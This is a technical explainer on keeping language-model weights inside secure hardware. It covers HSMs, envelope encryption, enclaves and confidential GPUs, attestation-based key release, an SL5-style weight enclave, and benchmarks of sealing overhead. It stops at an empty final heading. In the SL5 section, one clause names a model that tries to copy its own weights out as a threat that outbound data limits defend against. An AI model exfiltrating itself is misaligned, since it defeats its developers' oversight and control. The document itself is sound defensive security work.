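# Serving, fine-tuning and merging AI models whose weights are locked in secure hardware

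## What it means to keep model weights in secure hardware

A large language model consists of an architecture, which sets the order of a long series of matrix multiplications, and weights, the numbers learned in training that those multiplications use. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Anyone with a readable copy of the model can run it on their own machines, retrain it for other purposes and share it, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

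Encryption protects model weights on a disk or a network link, but not while the model is running, because the hardware has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers, would remove the need to decrypt them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets it aside as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model to get answers).

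Hardware custody is the practical alternative, in which the weights are usable only inside hardware that gives out no readable copy, even to the machine's owner. How several kinds of hardware divide the work determines whether a large model can run this way at acceptable speed and cost, and whether the model's owner can still fine-tune, merge and replace weights that nobody may look at.

Three parties have a stake in the arrangement. The model owner, which trained the model or adapted someone else's with its own data, wants to keep the weights and architecture secret. The data owner sends the model questions and documents and wants to keep them secret. The service provider, a cloud company or the operator of a private cluster, supplies the machines and wants to be able to show the other two that it cannot see their secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat each party as a possible attacker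 of the others. One organisation can fill two of the roles. For example, a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both data owner and service provider. This is a hard case for the model owner because the hospital has physical access to the machines.

Theft by outsiders matters as much as mistrust between business partners. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND sets out five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, address attackers up to the most capable states. According to Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), the report strongly recommends that those two levels use confidential computing, wherever it is available, to process data inside hardware-protected areas.

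### What a hardware security module does

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. To sign a certificate, a certificate authority sends the data to the module, which computes the signature internally and returns only the result. Banks use HSMs in the same way to check PINs. According to IBM's data sheet for the 4770, an HSM on a plug-in card for its mainframes, the card destroys its secrets and permanently stops working if someone tries to drill into the module or manipulate its power or temperature.

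An HSM can hold one master key and use it to encrypt, or "wrap", any number of other keys, which can then be stored elsewhere. According to IBM's documentation, wrapped keys can safely be stored on unprotected media, because only an HSM with the right master key can decrypt them. To encrypt or decrypt a file with a wrapped key, the host computer has to send the file through the HSM.

The security guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) applies this practice to AI: operators should encrypt model weights in storage and keep the keys in an HSM, for decryption on demand. This leaves open where the decrypted weights go. Nobody serves a language model from inside an HSM, because of how often a model reads its weights. Keeping the weights there would seem to be the most secure option, and makers do let customers run their own programs inside the casing. IBM does this through User Defined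 Extensions, and Entrust, another HSM maker, through a toolkit named CodeSafe.

### How a model reads its weights

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens together, so a single pass over the weights serves many tokens, and the limit is usually how fast the chip can multiply. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model must pass over all its weights at every step, and the limit is usually how fast the weights can move from memory to the arithmetic units.

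Batching sharply reduces the number of weight reads needed per token. A server that decodes 64 requests together reads the weights once per step and produces 64 tokens, one for each user. This doesn't shorten any one user's wait, because each answer still takes as many steps as it has tokens.

Two measurements follow from the two phases. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a benchmark post by the company that makes most of the GPUs in question, defines time to first token as the delay from submitting a request to the first generated token, and time per output token as the delay for each token once the answer is streaming. Prefill, plus any time in a queue, dominates the former; decode sets the latter. For an answer of *n* tokens the total wait is roughly

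time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time per output token.

When the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes about 10.5 seconds, nearly all of it decode. A small delay at every decode step therefore adds far more to the user's wait than the same delay once per request, and a delay at start-up adds nothing to it.

### Why the model does not run inside the HSM

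A dense model uses every weight to produce each token. If it has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, every decoding step reads about 70 GB. A data-centre GPU, which reads its own memory at several terabytes a second, takes one or two hundredths of a second to do this. A device that had to decrypt the weights at 1 GB a second as it read them would need 70 seconds per token.

Real HSMs fall on both sides of that round number. Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, a product brief of July 2026, rates the top models at 17,000 operations a second with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that encrypts data and also detects tampering. The brief does not give the size of an operation, so this figure cannot be converted to bytes a second. The two fast network ports carry 10 gigabits a second each, or 2.5 GB a second together, and at that rate the weights need 28 seconds just to arrive. Entrust's 2026 data sheet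 for its nShield 5s card gives speeds for signing, key generation and key agreement but none for bulk encryption, which suggests that customers buy the card mainly for the tasks listed. The card connects through four lanes of the PCIe 2.0 bus, which carry at most 2 GB a second.

Actual encryption is much slower than these delivery limits. IBM (2020) measured its Crypto Express7S card, a predecessor of the 4770, in a z15 mainframe. With eight jobs feeding it, one card encrypted 198.6 MiB a second in 1 MiB blocks, using AES with a 256-bit key. For Azure Cloud HSM, a rented service, Microsoft publishes a limit of 10,000 AES decryptions a second, at 4 KB each, with at least one of its three hardware partitions available.

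| Device | Basis of the figure | Rate | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 790 models (Thales) | Ceiling of the two fibre ports | 2.5 GB/s | 28 seconds |
| nShield 5s (Entrust) | Ceiling of the connector | 2 GB/s | 35 seconds |
| Crypto Express7S (IBM) | Measured encryption, one card | 208 MB/s | 5.6 minutes |
| Azure Cloud HSM (Microsoft) | Published limit, one partition | 41 MB/s | 28 minutes |

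Even at the Thales ceiling, a 500-token answer would take almost four hours.

Several things could shorten this time, but not by enough. A z15 accepts sixteen of the IBM cards, which with perfect scaling would cut 5.6 minutes to 21 seconds. Some HSMs are much faster than others. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* reports up to a million AES-GCM operations a second, and if each covered 4 KB, a single card would process the weights in 17 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model in NVIDIA's benchmark, activates about 17 billion of its 397 billion, so at one byte per weight a step over the Thales ports would take about 7 seconds, which is still hundreds of times slower than a GPU.

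An HSM has too little memory to decrypt the weights once and keep them inside. Thales lists up to 64 MB for its largest HSMs, and 70 GB is about 1,100 times that. An HSM also lacks the hardware for the arithmetic. A dense model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 140 billion in this case, while an HSM card draws about 25 watts and has chips designed for cryptography. An HSM that could serve the model would need tens of gigabytes of fast memory and thousands of arithmetic units behind its tamper barrier, which would effectively make it a tamper-resistant GPU.

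### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption avoids this problem by having the HSM decrypt only a small key. The model owner generates a data encryption key, encrypts the weights with it, and then encrypts that key with a second one, the key encryption key, which stays in the HSM. The encrypted, or "wrapped", data key can sit in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights. A computer that needs the weights sends the wrapped key to the HSM, gets the data key back and decrypts the weights itself.

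An AES-256 key is 32 bytes, about two billion times smaller than the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. Azure Cloud HSM would need 28 minutes to process those weights, but it can unwrap up to 10,000 AES-256 keys a second.

IBM has measured encryption speeds on the z15, which has encryption circuits in its main processors as well as a separate HSM card. In what IBM calls protected-key mode, the card unwraps the key, wraps it again under a key that only the processor's circuits can use, and hands it over. The operating system never has the plain key in its memory, so the key keeps most of its protection. One processor core then encrypts at 3.6 GB a second, compared with 208 MB a second on the card using the same cipher. With AES-GCM the core reaches 12.6 GB a second, enough to encrypt 70 GB in under six seconds.

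Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to exceed the amount of data one key can safely encrypt. AES-GCM accepts at most about 68.7 GB per message, so the owner must encrypt even this mid-sized model in pieces. Envelope encryption also lets the owner use a new data key for each model or copy while the HSM protects the same few keys as before.

Envelope encryption leaves the computer that decrypts the weights exposed. That computer holds the data key and, soon afterwards, the unencrypted weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator could read both from memory, so the HSM would have protected the weights only until they were used.

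### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. The processor also switches off debugging inside the enclave, so nobody can pause the program or trace its steps. The processor can also produce signed evidence of which program is running.

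Enclaves differ in how much they protect. Intel's SGX protects part of a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is then called a confidential virtual machine. An SGX enclave contains less code that could have a flaw. A confidential virtual machine can run existing software with few changes, which is a major advantage for software as large as a language model server, but it also contains an operating system and background services, and a bug in any of them could expose the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out machines with some form of this protection.

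Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the CPU, so the protected area has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. The first connects a GPU without its own protection to a CPU enclave, and the processor or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) blocks everyone else's access to the GPU. Data then travels from CPU to GPU unencrypted, and they call this approach "not airtight". The second uses a confidential GPU, which has built-in support for keeping the host out of its memory and encrypting its traffic with the CPU enclave.

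In principle, such a GPU could receive the key itself, and the CPU would only forward data it cannot read. The design NVIDIA describes has two protected areas, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. The confidential virtual machine on the CPU receives the key, decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and places them in a bounce buffer, which is staging memory that both devices can access. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into its own memory.

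After that, the weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory, protected by the hardware's access controls, for as long as the model runs. Every decoding step reads them at the memory's normal speed. The main difference from the HSM is that the 70 GB of weights is decrypted when the model loads, and ongoing encryption covers only the much smaller stream of prompts, commands and output tokens. Tests have to measure how much encrypting that stream slows the model, and how well each device withstands an attacker who can open it up.

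### How the key reaches the enclave

An enclave holds no secrets when it starts. Its program, the enclave image, is not encrypted, so anyone who handles the file could read a key stored in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore make the image a generic loader, which can fetch, decrypt and run a model but contains nothing specific to any one model. The key has to come from outside, and whoever sends it needs to know that the request comes from a genuine enclave.

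Attestation proves which software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, the hardware computes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software it loads, from the early boot code up to the program itself. Changing even one byte of the program changes its hash, so it no longer matches the expected one. The hardware puts the measurements into an attestation document and signs it with a key that software cannot access. In NVIDIA's GPUs, the factory fuses this key into the chip.

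The reference design relies on a key management service, a server that holds the key encryption key and applies a written policy on who may use that key. The server is usually backed by HSMs. Key release works as follows.

1. A loader program belonging to the service provider starts the enclave on the host and opens a tunnel, which is the enclave's only connection to the outside. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key come in through it.
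2. The enclave generates a one-time pair of keys. It keeps the private key in its protected memory and has the hardware include the public key in the signed attestation document.
3. Through the tunnel, the enclave sets up an encrypted connection to the key management service and sends it the attestation document with the wrapped data key.
4. The service verifies the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If the program is not on the approved list, the procedure ends here.
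5. The service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key from the document and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads the model.

The host carries every message in this exchange but can't read any that matter, because the data key is encrypted to the enclave's one-time public key. An attacker who records the reply, or even breaks the connection's own encryption, gets only an encrypted data key that no one but that enclave can decrypt. The attacker also can't substitute their own public key, because the hardware's signature covers the original.

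With a confidential GPU, the evidence has to cover both the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the GPU's signed report and the CPU's measurements against a reference list of known good states. The model's decryption key can go into the confidential virtual machine only after this check. According to NVIDIA, this typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. The design supports this claim, since none of these steps is repeated when a user sends a prompt.

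The policy check can fail if the policy or the code that applies it is flawed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways this can happen. A key service that validates signatures carelessly will release the key to a malicious image. One that accepts an enclave in debug mode releases the key to a program that an attacker can watch. An old enclave version with a known flaw remains dangerous until someone removes it from the approved list. Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, so it matters where the key service runs and who controls it.

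Attestation also cannot show that a program is safe, however carefully it is configured. It only identifies the program, so an approved program that writes the weights to its output will still pass. Someone has to read the source code and check that the measured binary was built from it, and neither the model owner nor the service provider can simply trust the other's build. The paper's main answer is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source, gets a byte-for-byte identical file and compares hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the enclave image. Where that isn't the case, the parties can analyse the finished binary or agree on one that a third party has built and checked.

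Under this arrangement, a model owner no longer has to trust the service provider's staff, but does have to trust the makers of the CPU and the GPU, whose keys sign the evidence, and the people who audited a fairly small loader program.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

Owners seldom leave a model unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training a base model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's support transcripts or a body of case law. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which produces a second model as large as the first and adds another 70 GB to encrypt, store and load.

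Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. It leaves the base weights fixed and trains a correction to them. For one weight matrix of the base model, W₀, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*, and their product has the same shape as W₀. The number *r*, the rank, is small. It restricts the kinds of correction that the adapter can express, and in exchange there is far less to train.

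An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds 67,108,864 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter for that matrix, B and A each hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so the adapter has 262,144 in total, 1/256 as many as the matrix.

There are two ways to use a finished adapter. The first is to compute the product BA and add it to W₀. The model then runs as fast as before, but it is again a complete new set of weights. The second is to keep the adapter separate and compute W₀x + B(Ax) for each input x. This takes a little extra arithmetic at every step, but it lets one copy of the base model serve many adapters. Model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models arithmetically, starts from the same kind of addition.

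The adapter is small enough to send, store and replace easily, but training it requires the full base weights W₀, even though they never change, because every training step runs data through the base model and passes gradients back through it. A sealed model must therefore be fine-tuned inside hardware that is authorized to unseal its weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers inference but not fine-tuning. In the ordinary case they describe, the owner seals a model after training and fine-tuning it, and until then the weights are stored unencrypted on the owner's storage. For models that even the owner's staff should not be able to copy, the paper gives two options. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy once the sealed one exists, or train inside an enclave from the start and encrypt the weights before they leave it.

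## Four views on whether hardware custody is practical

Researchers and companies disagree about whether a model's readable weights should be held in a GPU already on sale, a small enclave beside an ordinary GPU, machines inside a heavily guarded building, or a new kind of chip. They disagree partly because they have different machines and different thieves in mind.

### Sealing the whole model in today's GPUs

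NVIDIA and two companies that have tested its hardware, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil, hold that an owner can already lock an entire large model in confidential GPUs and lose only a few percent of throughput. They are not neutral, since NVIDIA makes the GPUs and Tinfoil serves all its models from enclaves.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, make the case for Confidential.ai. They consider it settled that sealed serving works and ask how much it slows serving, because most operators would give up the protection if it halved their throughput. On a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, they measured a loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, though some losses in its own test reached 7.5%.

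The best argument for this view is that secure hardware slows the work only when data, commands or signals cross an encrypted link, and programmers can rewrite the serving software to reduce that delay. Once the weights are decrypted in GPU memory, the matrix multiplications run at almost full speed. Verma and Drean (2026) write that "GPU math is free" in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, their account for Tinfoil.

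Without such rewriting, sealing slows serving much more. Verma and Drean found that it added about 1% to the time per output token with software adapted to confidential GPUs, but from 30% to over 100% with an unadapted version of vLLM, a popular serving program. They point out that this falls short of the promise that customers can move existing software over unchanged.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models offered as a service, agrees that confidential GPUs make hardware isolation practical for large language models. According to the survey, this isolation can also protect a developer's model on a customer's own hardware, as with the hospital that licenses a model. The survey lists side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect traces such as timing, among the known limits.

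Engineers who take this route lose detailed GPU profiling and some GPU timers, which confidential mode disables because they could leak protected data. The low overhead is worth accepting only if the protection holds, which Asad and Grunseid assumed rather than tested.

### Hiding only the secret part

Research on partitioned protection mostly focuses on phones, laptops and other user-owned machines. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the hardware in use has no GPU enclave, and that mature support is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server GPUs. Many user-owned machines do have a CPU enclave, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these enclaves have too little protected memory and computing power to serve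 a whole language model.

They propose splitting the work between the enclave and an ordinary GPU. The enclave disguises the weight matrices and sends them to the GPU, which does the large multiplications. The enclave then corrects the results and does the lighter steps itself. In *LoRO*, Xiong et al. (2025) report an average latency of 1.49 times normal for their scheme, compared with 112 times when the enclave does everything.

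The secret part may also be small. If an owner has fine-tuned a public base model, a thief lacks only the changes. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a common design that puts all the LoRA adapters trained on private data inside the enclave. They consider the resulting traffic between the enclave and the rest of the machine too slow, and propose shielding only the adapters that would help a thief most.

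Partitioning leaves the disguised weights in the attacker's hands, so the protection depends on the mathematics of the disguise as well as on the hardware. The enclave must undo the disguise with little computation, or it gains nothing by using the GPU, and disguises that meet this requirement have repeatedly failed. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow and that the efficient ones are insecure. Liu and colleagues recovered working models from one prominent scheme, and Zhou and colleagues found a weakness that several schemes share.

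The claim that enclaves are too small and slow has also weakened. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran whole models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B, inside TrustZone on a small development board. Decoding slowed by an average of only 1.3–4.9%, depending on the model and task. Earlier designs that shielded a whole model used only the CPU, while TZ-LLM also lets the enclave use the board's neural processing unit, a processor for AI arithmetic. This suggests that the missing accelerator, not the enclave itself, caused much of the slowness. TZ-LLM does not defend against physical attacks on the board's memory, which TrustZone leaves unencrypted.

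None of this contradicts Confidential.ai's results, because Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude confidential GPUs from their analysis. Their claim about small enclaves applies to hardware that Asad and Grunseid did not use.

### Making the building the boundary

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. In the group's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to a billion dollars. They do not rely on any single device to stop this attacker.

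One proposal is to draw the security boundary around a Weight Enclave, an isolated network zone inside one facility. The zone contains every system that needs direct access to the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or research on the model's inner workings. Hardware at the edge of the zone limits how much data can leave per second.

The argument for limiting outgoing data is that a model is far larger than its answers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 TB. The draft sets no figure for the limit, but at 1 MB a second, a thief using the whole link would need more than eleven days to extract those weights. The same link could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, and it works equally against an outside hacker, an employee and a model that tries to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues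 acknowledge that it stops working if the zone has to send out an amount of data comparable to the model's size.

Under this view, the heaviest operating burden is acceptable. The building must meet the standards that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified information. Staff cannot write and run code interactively inside the Weight Enclave, because every program must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because large transfers between Weight Enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media.

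The network also has no outside connections, so a model inside it cannot serve the public online. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. Their approach does not help an owner who wants to install a model on a customer's premises.

### Building an HSM for models

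Another view is that real custody needs a purpose-built accelerator. The model's owner would load the weights into the device's permanent memory. The device would then accept prompts and return answers, but have no function for reading the weights out. If it also withstood physical attack, customers could run a closed model on it in their own buildings.

The main argument for a device that can only run inference is that it would leave much less software to check. A GPU is a general-purpose machine, so the software approved for it needs a thorough audit. The same argument supports hardware security modules (HSMs), which protect keys partly by allowing very few operations on them.

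Thiergart and colleagues do not ask for a device this limited, but their requirements for future accelerators cover much of the same ground. An accelerator in a Weight Enclave should:

- prove its identity with a key built in at the factory, and store its keys where the host computer cannot read them;
- control access to its own memory, so that even the host's administrator cannot override it;
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators;
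- refuse to run unsigned code, down to the individual operations that make up a workload;
- have tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the compute cores.

Current products do not provide everything on this list. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell GPUs depend on a CPU enclave for memory isolation and code verification, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

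Signed code is not enough either, because an attacker who controls the host could combine approved operations into a harmful sequence. For example, one operation might copy data between two areas of memory and another might send an area's contents to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but together they could leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require a trusted CPU. Alternatively, the owner could allow only large combined operations that someone has verified as safe.

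RAND's advice for its top two security levels supports the same conclusion. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the enclave should protect against physical attacks, generate and store the weights' encryption key itself, and run only code that was specified, audited and signed in advance.

The drawbacks are long lead times and less flexibility. Chip makers have to build these features in before they finalise a design for manufacture, so AI developers have to ask for them years ahead, and the draft standard lists timely availability as an open question. A device that only loads weights and runs inference could not fine-tune them, so the owner would have to make every change on other hardware that can read the weights. The accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues want could fine-tune models, but they would need more approved software, and someone would have to check it.

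### Which views fit together

Confidential GPUs and a guarded building complement each other. The building keeps out people who might open the machines, an attack that GPU makers don't claim to prevent. The GPUs protect the weights from a compromised host inside the building, and the limit on outbound data slows any leak through an approved but faulty program. The draft standard already includes chip protection as one of several layers. Its listed contributors include Verma, who is Tinfoil's chief executive, and staff of Anthropic and Irregular, though being listed does not imply agreement with the whole draft.

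A purpose-built accelerator could later replace the GPUs in such a system. The key management service would need to accept the new device's attestation and release the key to it, but most of the system would stay the same. An owner can therefore start with confidential GPUs while pressing chip makers for stronger hardware.

Partitioned protection is harder to combine with the others because it substitutes for a trusted accelerator. An owner with a confidential GPU has little reason to disguise the weights from it, and an outbound limit is useless once the disguised weights are on a thief's own machine. A developer could still use different methods for different models, keeping its largest models on sealed servers and running small versions on phones under partitioned protection or a system like TZ-LLM.

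### The questions that divide them

Which of these costs an owner should accept depends on five questions.

1. How much does protection add to the cost of each token? Asad and Grunseid's 1–3% and Verma and Drean's figure of over 100% can both be right, because they tested different software under different loads.

2. Does the cost stay small at scale? The largest models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid measured this within one server. They expect serving across several servers to be harder, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory.

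3. What does it cost to change the model? Sealed weights have to pass through the slow encrypted link every time they load. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports 45–70% higher throughput without sealing when a server keeps swapping models. This hardly matters to a provider with one model, but it could matter a great deal to one with dozens of fine-tuned versions.

4. Which attackers does the protection stop? A curious cloud administrator, the owner of a phone, a technician with a probe and a state intelligence service have very different abilities. Even supporters of confidential GPUs describe the protection differently: Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, while Verma and Drean show that memory as unencrypted. The difference matters most against someone who can open the machine.

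5. Can fine-tuning and merging stay inside? Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 10–13% for training on confidential GPUs, and Verma and Drean measured 18–32%. Merging adds a further difficulty, because one protected system needs access to the readable weights of several models, which may belong to different owners.

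## What sealing adds to the time per token

In published tests on machines with one GPU, sealing reduced throughput by anywhere from under 1% to more than a third. The loss depends mainly on how often the serving software uses the encrypted link between the CPU and the GPU, and whether the GPU sits idle while it does.

### Arithmetic inside the GPU

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured the speed of arithmetic inside a sealed NVIDIA B300 GPU for Phala, a confidential-computing company. Large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. When they chained 96,000 multiplications into a single command, leaving the CPU idle until the end, the run took 7.04 seconds sealed and 7.03 seconds unsealed.

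Sealing slowed a test of the GPU's memory by about 9%. In serving tests by the same researchers, it slowed the server by only about 1% after they changed how the server scheduled its work. The smaller slowdown in serving is unexpected because decode depends heavily on memory speed.

### The cost of each command

To run a language model, a GPU depends on a stream of commands from a program on the CPU. Each command tells the GPU to run a function (a "kernel"), copy a block of data or report when some work is done. A single decoding step can take hundreds of commands.

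Normally the GPU fetches commands and data directly from the CPU's memory. The GPU can't access an enclave's memory, so under sealing NVIDIA routes data in both directions through the bounce buffer. Commands are also encrypted and go to a small control processor on the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid timed these commands on a B200 and found that sealing raised the time to submit one kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Verma and Drean measured a rise from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300, and found that most of the added time went on setup before the encryption. The delay is therefore about the same however much work the kernel does.

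Asad and Grunseid then served Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on one B200 with vLLM 0.22, handling eight requests at a time. Without sealing, the server produced 1,772 tokens a second. Each step yields eight tokens, one per request, so a step took 4.51 ms. They put the number of submissions per step at about 185, which gives an added delay of

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.28 ms.

Sealing made the step 50% longer, at 6.79 ms, and cut throughput by a third, to 1,179 tokens a second. The same result can therefore appear as a 50% overhead or a 33% loss. The operator would need 50% more GPUs to maintain its previous output.

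Larger batches reduce this overhead, because the number of submissions stays about the same while the GPU does more work in each step. Asad and Grunseid project that it would fall from 50% towards 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

### Recording a step as one graph

CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, lets a program record a series of commands as a graph and replay it with one submission. Asad and Grunseid used a synthetic program to test what this saves. The program imitates one decoding step of a 36-layer model, with about 181 kernels.

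| How the CPU submits the step | Unsealed | Sealed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 times |
| As one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 times |

Both versions do the same arithmetic, so nearly all the slowdown in the first row comes from submitting the kernels separately. The extra 3.7 ms is about 20 microseconds per kernel, well above the 12 measured in isolation, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum than as a constant.

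Real servers rarely get the full benefit. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Asad and Grunseid blame these splits for the 185 submissions in their example. With graphs switched off entirely, sealing slowed the same model from 246 tokens a second to 127. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added 25–35 percentage points to its decoding overhead. Tools that inspect a model's internal values as it runs can force the server to do without graphs.

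### The readback that blocks the scheduler

At the end of each step, the GPU sends the newly chosen tokens back to the CPU. This readback is tiny, but its timing matters a great deal. The server's scheduler, which decides what goes into each step, normally requests the copy and, without waiting for it, prepares the next step while the GPU is still working, which is called overlap.

Under sealing, the copy request can block the scheduler until the data has passed through the bounce buffer and the CPU has decrypted it. The scheduler can't launch the next step until then, so the GPU sits idle once it finishes its current work.

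Yin and Wang confirmed that a copy labelled "non-blocking" still blocked the CPU thread for the whole transfer. With sealing, spreading small copies over 16 parallel queues instead of one barely reduced the time per copy, from 40 microseconds to 39. Without sealing, the time fell from 17 microseconds to 13.

Asad and Grunseid saw the effect on a B200 running Qwen3-8B with the released version of SGLang 0.5.13, another popular serving program. Sealing cut throughput by 34–39%. With 64 requests in progress, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and power draw from 687 to 543 watts, as expected if the GPU was waiting rather than doing extra work.

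The remedy is to move the readback to a separate worker thread. The copy then blocks only the worker, so the scheduler can keep preparing the next step. NVIDIA lists this change among its improvements to SGLang, and Verma and Drean report that TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program, works the same way. In one of their single-GPU tests, Asad and Grunseid found that patches including this worker cut the sealed time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which they describe as matching the unsealed time.

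Two smaller problems also need software changes:

- **Kernel selection.** Serving software often times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. The GPU timers that confidential mode restricts can return nonsense, even negative durations, so the software may choose badly. The patched version reads a different clock.
- **Pinned memory.** Programmers usually speed up transfers by locking the data in place in the CPU's memory. Verma and Drean found that sealing cut this path on a B300 from 55.7 GB a second to between 4 and 11. The ordinary path fell only from 19.2 to 15.0, which made it the faster of the two.

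### Why the headline figures differ so much

Asad and Grunseid report losses of 34–39%, about 2% and under 1% on a single B200 GPU. The 34–39% loss was with Qwen3-8B, where sealing eliminated the overlap.

The 2% comes from Nemotron-3-Super-120B. This model carries a running state from each token to the next, so SGLang cannot prepare a step early and turns overlap off. Even the unsealed server therefore ran without overlap, and sealing could not remove it. The loss from sealing fell from 2.8% with 16 requests in progress to 1.7% with 64.

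The figure of under 1% comes from Qwen2.5-72B on patched SGLang, with 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers and up to 32 requests at once. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The comparison with Qwen3-8B overstates the patches' effect, because each step takes longer on a 72-billion-parameter model, so the same delay would be a smaller share of it even without the patches. The fall from 8.68 to 5.63 ms is better evidence that the patches work.

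A low overhead with overlap switched off can also be misleading, because the unsealed server is slower without overlap too. Yin and Wang measured sealed and unsealed servers, each with and without overlap, running Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with vLLM and 128 concurrent requests.

| | Overlap on | Overlap off |
|---|---|---|
| Unsealed | 4,522 tokens/s | 4,153 tokens/s |
| Sealed | 3,550 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

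With overlap off, sealing adds about 1% to the time per token. But the fastest sealed set-up takes 9% longer per token than the fastest unsealed one. The table also shows that vLLM's default setting speeds up an unsealed server but slows down a sealed one.

Yin and Wang wrote their own worker-thread patch for vLLM to restore the overlap. With 512 requests at once, it raised sealed throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, against 6,020 unsealed. By these figures, the patch closed about half the gap and brought sealed throughput to 92% of unsealed, though Yin and Wang describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap. They caution that they lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test.

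Light traffic can hide the time that sealing adds to each token. When Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests a second, sealing reduced output by 1.1%, because the request rate, not the server's speed, limited how many tokens it produced.

### Disagreement over what slows vLLM

Asad and Grunseid attribute vLLM's loss to the number of submissions. Yin and Wang reject that explanation for their own tests, in which sealing lengthened a step by 8.7 ms. Adding that much time would take more than 700 submissions at 12 microseconds each. Using a profiler, they traced almost the entire slowdown to small copies into newly allocated memory, each of which took 44 times as long as without sealing.

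The copies may not be the root cause either. Yin and Wang tried reusing the same memory and combining some of the copies, but only switching off overlap helped much. The copies were probably slow because other traffic on the link was delaying them.

Both explanations may hold, for different loads. With a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests, a step lasts under 5 ms, so the CPU has little time to submit the next commands before the GPU runs out of work. Yin and Wang's steps lasted more than 20 ms, long enough to hide much of the submission time. Still, the close match in Asad and Grunseid's arithmetic doesn't prove that submissions caused the whole 2.28 ms. They cite the same vLLM result elsewhere in their paper as typical of a server without the readback patch.

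### Request length and speculative decoding

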